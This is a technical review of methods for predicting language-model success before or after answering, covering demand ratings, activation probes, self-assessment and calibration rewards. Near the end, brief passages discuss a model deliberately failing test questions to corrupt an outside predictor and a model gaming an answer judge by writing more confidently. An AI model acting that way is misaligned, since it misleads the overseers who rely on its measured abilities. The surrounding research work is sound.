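The same ratings can measure a subject model's abilities. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plot the model's success rate at each demand level and fit a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is roughly the level where the curve crosses 50%. To keep other demands from distorting the curve, they include a question at a given level only if none of its other ratings is higher. The medical calculation, for example, counts towards the applied-science curve at level 5 but not towards the logical reasoning curve at level 3.

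LLaMA-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. If a benchmark designer added 500 copies of every level-5 question, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The ability score also does not depend on which other models took the test, unlike estimates in item response theory, which fits the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of questions jointly.

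An ability profile can predict success without a trained assessor. For a model with abilities aᵢ and a question with demands dᵢ, the researchers' formula is:

P = [ (1/19) × ( Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + (1 − u)^r ) ]^(1/r)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns each gap between ability and demand into a probability, u is unguessability as a fraction, and r controls how much the weakest areas count. Of the three values of r tested, 0.25 gave the best AUROC.

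If both questions in the earlier table are open-ended, the formula gives an imaginary model with an ability of 4 on every scale a 66% chance of success on the medical calculation and 77% on the population question. It ranks the questions sensibly but gives unreasonable probabilities. On applied science alone, the model's chance on the medical question would be 27%, but the many scales on which the question is easy raise the average. An open-ended question also cannot get more than 81%, however easy it is, because its guessing term is zero.

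Zhou and colleagues report that this formula has a weighted AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106, nearly ten times the trained forest's calibration error on familiar tasks. The abilities came from results on the same battery, so the AUROC can't be compared with the scores on new benchmarks.

The profile can also help explain a surprising score. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. The reasoning demands were mostly at level 3 in the easy half and level 4 in the hard half. These levels are close to the model's own, where its success rate falls most steeply as demands rise. This explanation came after the scores were known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast would be.

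Ability estimates for the strongest models are less certain because the battery has no levels above 5. To fit each curve, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this point half the total weight, so estimates well above 5 depend heavily on that assumption.

### Can a language model rate the demands reliably?

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions on each scale, 900 in all, with three people rating each question. When their ratings differed by two or more levels, they discussed the question until they agreed. They settled smaller differences by majority vote.

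Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they are as spread out as random ones. Agreement among the three people's first ratings averaged 0.83. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression. By the index's usual formula, 0.86 is consistent with a typical difference of about 0.9 levels, which is close to a factor of ten under the rule of thumb. Some errors were much larger. For example, GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation 4 for applied science, while the people rated it 0.

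Other checks by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the predictions do not depend on a particular rater. Ratings by DeepSeek-V3, another large model, gave nearly the same AUROCs as GPT-4o's (0.835, 0.809 and 0.739). When the researchers reordered the answer options of 200 questions, the agreement between GPT-4o's old and new ratings was 0.92.

GPT-4o was also the most predictable subject model, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. It remained the most predictable when the other two models did the rating, so this is not just because GPT-4o rates as hard the questions it finds hard. The selection of questions may have made it more predictable, because the researchers removed those on which GPT-4o's answer was difficult to grade but did not do the same for the other models.

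High average agreement also does not guarantee that every scale measures what its name suggests. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) reports a replication of 27 text-labelling tasks in which a language model's median accuracy was 0.85, but either precision or recall was below 0.5 on nine of the tasks. According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), a single agreement score can hide differences in what the ratings capture. This matters more for explaining failures than for predicting them, because a "logical reasoning" rating that reflects general difficulty could still predict failures well but would mislead a developer who wants to know what to improve.

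### Cost, newer models and other kinds of rating

Rating a new question takes 18 calls to a large language model, each with a long rubric, which may cost more than letting the subject model answer. The method is therefore a poor way to save money on short questions. It makes more sense when a run is long, when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the same ratings can serve many subject models. Using only the six most useful numbers would cut the rubrics from 18 to five.

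The results also need repeating on newer models. The strongest model tested, a December 2024 version of o1 at its low reasoning setting, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a much stronger model would leave few failures to learn from. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second rubric that splits the current top level into levels 5 to 10+. The comparison with averaged word embeddings should also be repeated, because those embeddings were weak and a modern embedding might transfer better.

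Evidence from other kinds of prediction is mixed. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to rate their own answers on several scales, including effort, ability and confidence. Effort was the most informative on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better on recall. The best scale for each model had an average AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points above confidence alone, but picking the best scale after seeing the results overstates the advantage. The models mainly rated answers they had already written, so the results support using several scales but do not test the demand rubrics.

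*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) provides some evidence against predicting success from rated demands. Models estimated the probability of facts about individual cases in a dataset. Their performance varied widely between different facts in the same dataset, and broad expertise in a subject did not explain the variation. Questions about two such facts could easily get almost the same knowledge ratings, and a demand-based assessor would then give them similar chances of success.

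Researchers have also begun to extend the approach to models' propensities, such as a tendency to take risks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the ADeLe ratings in its work on measuring them. A model that is able to answer a question may still fail because of how it tends to behave, and ratings of ability alone cannot predict such failures.

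## Predicting success from the model's internal activations

Rating a question's demands takes many extra calls to a large model. The subject model computes its own description of the question as soon as it reads the input, and using that description takes less computation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether the model will succeed.

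### How to train a probe

The procedure of Lugoloobi and colleagues is typical:

1. Run the model over the question without letting it answer, and save the activations. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only positions at the end can reflect the whole question. The researchers used the formatting tokens that come between the user's message and the model's reply.
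2. For each layer and position, fit a logistic regression from the activation to the success label.
3. Compare all the combinations on validation questions and keep the best one, then recalibrate and test it like any other assessor.

The regression minimises

cross-entropy + α × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. An activation can contain more numbers than there are training questions, so without the penalty the weights could fit the training labels perfectly by chance. The researchers tried eight values of α along with the layers and positions. Validation scores from such a wide search can be far too high. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, one chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on the validation questions and 0.63 on the test questions.

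The best layer for predicting success is usually in the middle or later part of the model. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) found that early layers predicted poorly and that predictive performance levelled off around the middle layers.

A probe needs the model to read the input, which takes more computation than counting words but far less than writing an answer. In *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters took 19 to 28 milliseconds to read a question on one graphics processor. If the model goes on to answer, little of this computation is wasted, because it had to read the question anyway. A probe also needs access to the model's weights, which is a stricter requirement because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their best models.

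### Results on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes for several of Alibaba's small Qwen models, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. For mathematics, the probes usually predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be right. For code, they predicted whether at least one of five programs would work.

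On MATH, the probes for two Qwen mathematics models and for GPT-OSS-20B had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 for word counts. On LiveCodeBench, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had a smaller advantage over word counts (0.91 against 0.86), and the probe for DeepSeek's model did slightly worse than word counts (0.81 against 0.83).

### What happens when the model reasons for longer

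Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The AUROC is an average over the same three benchmarks used for word counts, but the accuracy is for MATH alone. The table shows each benchmark separately and adds a fourth, from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Accuracy is in brackets.

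| Benchmark | Test questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 (87%) | 0.842 (91%) | 0.855 (92%) |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 (90%) | 0.660 (93%) | 0.680 (94%) |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 (40%) | 0.600 (83%) | 0.375 (93%) |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 (60%) | 0.735 (78%) | 0.691 (84%) |

The probe did not get worse on MATH. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the high-effort score depends on only two failures. With so few failures, even a random ranking would typically score about 0.2 above or below 0.5, so the 0.375 is very weak evidence. The decline on AMC is much stronger evidence because it is measured on thousands of questions and continues at each step.

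The researchers also trained a non-linear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. Its average AUROC at high effort was 0.76. They take this as a sign that the activations still contain the information but a linear probe can no longer extract all of it. The gain over the linear probe comes entirely from the two failures on AIME. The network scored 0.823 on MATH and 0.610 on GSM8K, both below the linear probe.

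### Human difficulty and model difficulty

The AMC problems come with difficulty ratings estimated from the results of many students, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could train one probe to predict how hard a problem is for people and another to predict how often the model solves it. They evaluated both probes with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

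Some of this gap may come from noisy labels, because GPT-OSS-20B had only five runs per problem and solved many problems every time, so those problems can't be ranked against each other. But the gap was also large for the Qwen models, which had 50 runs per problem, at about 0.86 against 0.64.

Human difficulty ratings predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures less well than the probe trained on its results, at every level of reasoning effort. As effort increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The model wrote longer answers to problems that people find hard, including many that it solves reliably, so a long answer is a poor sign that it will fail.

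### The routing experiment

Lugoloobi and colleagues then used the probes to choose between five options for each MATH problem: two 7-billion-parameter models and the three effort levels of GPT-OSS-20B. The router picked the option with the highest predicted success minus a penalty for cost.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router | 92.1% | $12.56 |
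| Router with no cost penalty | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Perfect knowledge of each result | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matched the accuracy of high effort at 69% lower cost. Most of that saving needs no probe, though, because medium effort alone costs 71% less and loses only 0.6 points. The 93.1% accuracy is more impressive, because no single option reached it. On GSM8K the router gained nothing, since the Qwen mathematics model was as accurate and cost slightly less.

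### A correctness direction for factual questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler probe. They averaged the activations for the questions a model answered correctly, did the same for those it answered wrongly, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the activation for a new question and m is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far h lies along the line from typical failures to typical successes. It can rank questions, but it is not a probability.

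The researchers computed this direction from trivia questions (TriviaQA) for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on embeddings of the same questions. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 |
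| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 |

On trivia, the embeddings were slightly better, and a stronger classifier trained on them (boosted decision trees) averaged 0.86. The activations were clearly better on most unfamiliar subjects. This suggests that the embedding-based predictors learned which trivia topics a model is weak on, which is little help in predicting its success on questions about cities or sums. The correctness direction also captured something like confidence, because questions that a model answered with "I don't know" lay at its far negative end. About 160 training questions were enough to find a usable direction.

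The trivia direction classified 50% of questions correctly on GSM8K, whose simple word problems take several steps. Activations can contain useful information about such problems, but in a different direction. One computed from GSM8K results classified 65% to 67% of the questions correctly. Probes can also transfer from one math dataset to another. Those that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on MATH had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K, except the one for DeepSeek's model, which had an AUROC of 0.52.

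The models in *No Answer Needed* also scored unusually low on GSM8K, from 11% to 44%. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 36%, while a much smaller Qwen model scored 69% in the other study. The prompts probably led the models to answer without working through the steps, so the result may not apply to models that reason step by step.

### Reading one model to predict another

Another model's activations can also predict whether the subject model will succeed. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, ran each question through open models and trained classifiers on their activations to predict whether other models would answer correctly. With Qwen3.5-122B's activations, AUROC was 0.91 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A classifier covering all 11 models in this group averaged 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best method based on text embeddings.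 Processing the questions this way added less than 1% to the cost of answering them.

These scores pool questions from ten benchmarks, so they partly reflect which benchmarks are hard. In a stricter test on another group of models, the researchers removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from the training data. AUROC on those questions was 0.64, better than the best embedding method's 0.55 but far below the 0.88 for the same models on a mix of familiar benchmarks.

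Varshney and colleagues also found that another model's activations often predicted a subject model's success better than its own did. This weakens the idea that probes work because a model's activations contain information about its abilities that other models' activations lack. A probe trained on GPT-5's results can learn which questions GPT-5 fails from any model's activations that represent the questions well. The models whose activations predicted best were also recent and fairly large, so their advantage may simply come from representing the questions better.

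The predicting model doesn't have to be large, however. Milios and Pal used activations from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the success of much larger reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B. An embedding model of the same size did worse on every dataset they compared. Qwen's activations also predicted how long each model's answer would be, and therefore its cost.

### What a predictor gains by waiting

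A prediction made from the question alone cannot anticipate a mistake that the model makes on one attempt but not the next. Gnosis, which Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) present in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, makes its prediction after the model has written some or all of the answer. It uses the last layer's activations for the whole text and the attention maps, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size, so checking a 24,000-token answer takes about 25 milliseconds. It adds about 5 million parameters, and for GPT-OSS-20B, generating the training answers and training Gnosis cost about $25.

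On competition mathematics, Gnosis scored AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.96 for three Qwen3 models and 0.85 for GPT-OSS-20B. It scored 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia and 0.74 to 0.82 on MMLU-Pro. For one Qwen3 model, a probe that read only the final answer token scored 0.86 on mathematics, compared with 0.95 for Gnosis, so the rest of the text helps. Gnosis did not always beat an outside judge. On GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92, compared with 0.85 for Gnosis.

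Two features of the test probably inflate these numbers. Ghasemabadi and Niu removed outputs without a valid final answer, which made up 5% to 13% of the mathematics runs for these four models, but a user would count those runs as failures. The mathematics set also combines competitions of different difficulty, which tends to raise AUROC.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the 0.85 compares with 0.69 to 0.79 for the question-only probe on AMC problems. The questions differ, so the comparison shows only roughly how much waiting improves prediction. Gnosis came close to its best performance after 40% of the answer, so stopping a failing run then would save at most 60% of its output, while rejecting the question beforehand would save all of it.

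*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can predict correctness from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning, so an earlier check might be enough. On problems balanced for difficulty, reading more of the reasoning improved the predictions only a little.

### Why long reasoning may hide the outcome

The decline on AMC and GSM8K may occur because a model's success depends more on what happens after it reads the question. A model that answers immediately has done most of the relevant computation by the end of the prompt, but one that writes thousands of tokens first may correct an error or, by chance, make a new one. If chance explains the decline, no predictor that uses only the question could avoid it. Lugoloobi and colleagues have five answers per question at each effort level, which is enough to roughly compare how much results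 vary between attempts at different levels.

The failures that remain at high effort may also be harder to predict. Extra reasoning could fix failures on recognisably hard problems but leave those caused by careless slips, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Checking this would require reading the failed answers.

Linear probes may also miss information that a larger probe could use. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, compared the two on a partly trained version of the open model OLMo-3. The linear probe did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.50 on GSM8K and 0.47 on MATH, while a small neural network that read activations from many layers reached 0.78 on both. Running such a network at each level of reasoning effort would test this explanation better than the two AIME failures do.

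A simpler possibility is that the probes had too few failures to learn from. The AMC training set has only 640 problems. At the accuracies in the table, the model would fail about 250 of them at low effort but only about 100 at high effort. On MATH, where AUROC did not drop, the training set would include about 480 failures at high effort. Retraining the low-effort AMC probe with only 100 failures would show how much this matters, without any new runs of the model.

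A shortage of failures does not explain the results for DeepSeek's reasoning model, though. On MATH it was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort (91.4%), so its probe had about as many failures to train on. Yet the probe's AUROC was only 0.74, compared with 0.84 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.85 for the Qwen mathematics model of the same size.

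## Asking the model itself or training an outside predictor

A user who cannot read a model's activations can still ask the model how likely it is to succeed. This works on the day the model is released, before anyone has collected test records. Self-assessment takes five common forms, but only two give an estimate before the model answers.

| Form of self-assessment | Anticipative? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
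| Stated probability before attempting | Yes | One short call |
| Model trained to predict its own success from the question | Yes | Test results and training, then one reading of the question |
| Token probabilities of the answer | No | The run, and almost nothing more |
| Stated probability after answering | No | The run and a second call |
| Agreement among repeated answers | No | Several runs |

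Token probabilities take almost no extra compute to obtain, but they are often a weak signal of whether an answer is correct. In tests by Ghasemabadi and Niu, the average token probability of an answer had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.79 on trivia and 0.65 to 0.74 on MMLU-Pro, depending on the model. One problem is that a model can split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", which lowers the probability of each even though both are correct.

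### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the later work starts from two methods. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested both on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one of these methods, P(True), the model answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

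Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. With these changes, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall.

P(IK), the probability that "I know", is estimated before the model answers. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added a small output layer to the model, and trained the whole model to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. The table shows how well this worked on other tasks, with the Brier score in brackets. A question counted as a success if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

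| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 (0.151) | 0.873 (0.145) |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 (0.194) | 0.987 (0.042) |
| Python functions | 0.687 (0.164) | 0.881 (0.109) |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 (0.431) | 0.853 (0.108) |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 (0.200) | 0.752 (0.121) |

The model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were badly off. On the story task it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Asking the model therefore does not avoid the trouble that assessors have with new tasks.

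P(IK) adapted to information in the prompt, even though the researchers had trained the model only on questions without accompanying text. The model's estimated chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the hall of fame.

### Overconfidence on programming tasks

This kind of training requires test results, whereas most users simply ask the model whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured how well asking works for Llama, GPT and Claude models on the 1,140 Python tasks of BigCodeBench. The prompt asked the model to estimate its chance of solving a task in a single attempt and warned that failing after a confident forecast would have very serious consequences. The researchers ran each task separately to see whether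 the model succeeded. They switched off hidden reasoning so that reasoning models could not solve the task before forecasting whether they would succeed.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily and AUROC tended to rise as general capability increased. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend with capability.

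In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline any contract. Each model could solve half of its tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and made a growing profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more selective but no better at telling the tasks apart, since its AUROC did not improve. If a model's estimates for successes and failures form two equally wide bell curves and its AUROC is 0.7, it earns about 14 cents per contract by accepting the half it rates likelier to succeed and nothing by accepting them all.

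All the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. But those probabilities were too high, so the models earned less than they could have. The experiment does not test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, because the researchers took the contracts from 271 tasks that every model in the original set had solved and 193 that every one had failed. A forecaster who knew only which tasks are hard for language models in general could have scored perfectly.

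### Estimates during and after long tasks

In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models' forecasts of their own success did not reliably improve as they worked. Ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every tool call. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. For four of the ten models, the estimate after finishing had a significantly higher AUROC than the first one. Sonnet's AUROC rose and then fell, because its confidence climbed quickly on tasks it solved and more slowly on those it failed. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

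*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the model estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code or from the finished patch. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch first.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the patch | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
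|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before the run were slightly better than those made after reading the patch. With only 100 tasks, the differences could easily be chance (the 95% interval for the first 0.62 is 0.50 to 0.75), but there is no sign that reading the patch helped. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case the model estimated 45% before the run, noting that it might not know the right setting name, and 82% after seeing a tidy patch that turned out to be wrong.

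Looking for bugs lowered the estimates and improved calibration, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, fitting a logistic curve to the ordinary estimates worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30. But the corrected estimates barely distinguish successes from failures. With an AUROC of 0.58, nearly all of them must lie close to 35%.

Stronger models have since replaced all the models in both studies, and the Claude trend suggests that overconfidence may shrink. But anyone who wants to act on a model's stated probabilities should first compare them with some of its actual results.

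### Does a model know something an outsider cannot learn?

A model may have information about its own success that an outsider could not learn from its test record. Whether it does matters more than overconfidence in choosing between asking the model and training an outside predictor, because recalibration can fix overconfidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the standard for claiming that a model has such information: the model must do better than another model with the same outside information.

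The usual test is to train two models to predict their own success and each other's. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU. The predictor saw only the question in one version, as an assessor does, and also saw the subject's answer in the other. The table gives AUROC for the question-only version, followed in brackets by AUROC for the version with the answer.

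| Predictor | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 (0.838) | 0.753 (0.875) |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 (0.784) | 0.747 (0.788) |

Qwen predicted Llama's success slightly better than Llama did when both saw only the question, and much better when both also saw the answer. The researchers conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. Their main evidence is that Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This comparison is weak, and AUROC is a better measure here, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly and a predictor that always forecast success would be as accurate.

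Comparing the average of the two self-predictions with the average of the two cross-predictions cancels out differences in how good each predictor is and how predictable each subject is. When the predictors see only the question, self-prediction is ahead by 0.013 in AUROC. Two similar comparisons of smaller models in the same paper give gaps of 0.005 and 0.009. All three gaps favor self-prediction, but they are no larger than the noise. The paper reports two different AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself, 0.719 and 0.730.

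Kadavath and colleagues ran the same kind of test in 2022 on two models of equal size but with different training data. Self-prediction was ahead by 0.013 there too, but the entire lead came from one of the two models. If a private signal exists, it probably adds about 0.01 AUROC when the predictor sees only the question.

With the answer visible, self-prediction was behind by 0.017 for the large pair. A likely reason is that a model that gets an answer wrong because it lacks some knowledge also needs that knowledge to notice the error. A stronger model often has it. When Xiao and colleagues had five models judge one another without training, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, but it was less accurate at judging itself than at judging any other model.

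### Where a private signal does show up

Two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide any information about a model's success that only its own activations contain. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict a model's success from either its own activations or another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave almost no advantage. On factual questions, using them instead of the best outside model's changed AUROC by −0.014 to +0.021.

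They then tested the same probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong, about a fifth to a quarter of the total. On factual questions, a model's own activations now did better by up to 0.034, averaged over layers, and the advantage grew in the deeper layers. There was still no advantage on MATH. The researchers argue that recalling a fact depends on a model's particular memory, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in the problem itself and can be detected from the activations of any model that processes it.

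This is good evidence that activations contain some model-specific information, but the test exaggerates that information's value. Suppose Gemma's activations indicate whether Gemma will recall a fact. Over all questions, that helps predict Llama's success, because the two models usually agree. On the questions where they disagree, a correct signal about Gemma leads to a wrong prediction about Llama. Users don't know in advance which questions the models will disagree on, so the near-zero difference on the full test sets is closer to what they would gain.

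Studies of behaviour other than correctness have produced conflicting results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models' behaviour from their measured history better than those models predicted their own from the same history (an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19). But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of an answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. Some of that advantage may come from the model's access to its own reasoning text, although it also appeared in models that do not reason before answering. An explanation may well reveal more than a bare probability.

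### The case for each side

Since private information adds so little, the choice depends mostly on practical matters. Self-assessment needs no test records and can use anything in the prompt, such as an attached document. After the run, it can also use the worked answer, which often contains visible mistakes.

An outside predictor can learn from many models' records. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the pooled results of eight models and compared it with eight predictors, each trained on one model's results. Both kinds saw the question and the model's answer. The pooled predictor was better for all eight models, by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. For predicting Qwen3-8B's own success, training on its own record gave an AUROC of 0.835 and training on all eight records gave 0.867, so other models' results were more useful than any self-knowledge. When the predictor saw only the question,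 pooling still raised accuracy by about two percentage points. The pooled predictor took about an eighth of a second per question.

The subject model also has little influence over an outside forecast made from the question, but it can more easily influence a judge that reads its answer. Xiao and colleagues found that predictions improved when they used the wording of an answer as well as the answer itself, so a model that learned to write more confidently could get higher scores from such a judge without being right more often.

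A model that deliberately failed some test questions could still corrupt the results used to train an outside predictor. Barkan and colleagues point out that to hit a particular lower score, a model would have to predict which questions it can solve. An overconfident model would miss more questions than it intended, which might reveal that it was failing on purpose.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

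Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Rewarding only correct answers gives it no reason to report doubt. One alternative, which Luo and colleagues describe as a baseline for their own method, subtracts a Brier penalty:

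reward = y − (s − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the confidence that the model states with it. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p² − (s − p)²

The best choice of s is therefore p, as always with the Brier score. Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by answering correctly more often, and it gains nothing by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. This partly addresses the worry that training a system both to perform well and to judge itself would make the two aims conflict.

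Luo and colleagues instead reward the model for being more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. They sort a batch of answers by stated confidence and give each a weight that rises with its rank. In a batch of ten, the weight is 0.1 for the least confident answer and 2.9 for the most confident. The model gains an answer's weight if the answer is correct and loses it otherwise. Compared with the Brier penalty, this improved the trade-off between errors and rejected answers on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. However, it doesn't reward accurate probabilities, so a user who needs them would have to recalibrate the model's stated confidence.

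Both methods train a confidence estimate that comes with the answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate at every step the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward depended on how well each estimate matched the final result. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Six reward formulas gave similar results in the one environment where Hathidara compared them.

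Part of this gain comes simply from the step number and the length of the output. A predictor that used only these two scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent in two of the three environments. Failed attempts probably tend to run longer, so a late step suggests failure. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained agent still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained one was near chance.

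He then trained the agent while it acted in a simulated household. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent solved no fewer tasks. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format. Most of the improvement came from the agent recognising at the first step which tasks it would fail. It still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

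The agent thus learned largely which tasks are too hard, as an assessor does from test records. Training for calibration loses the main advantage of self-assessment, which is that it needs no past results, and it also requires access to the model's weights. The benefit is that the model can make its own forecasts without a separate predictor.

### Which to use, and when to combine them

When a new model has no past results, asking it beforehand whether it will succeed is the only one of these methods that takes few resources. Its ranking of questions by likely success is more trustworthy than the probabilities it gives. A few hundred graded results are enough to correct its general overconfidence. With thousands of results, especially from several models on the same questions, an outside predictor is better for deciding whether to run the model at all.

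If the model is going to answer anyway, checking its answer usually predicts success on ordinary questions better than an estimate made beforehand, and a stronger model from another family is a better judge than the model that wrote the answer. For long coding tasks, there is little evidence so far that a model's review of its own patch is more reliable than its initial estimate, and running the tests is more informative than either.

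The two approaches also work in sequence. An assessor screens out questions the model will probably fail, and a judge checks the answers to the rest. To combine two forecasts of the same run, a user can fit a logistic regression on graded results, with the model's stated probability and the assessor's prediction as inputs. The regression corrects overconfidence and gives the stated probability little weight if it adds nothing to the assessor's prediction. Simpler rules are less reliable. Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of the estimates made before and after the run, which reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32, but any rule that lowers overconfident estimates would reduce this error.

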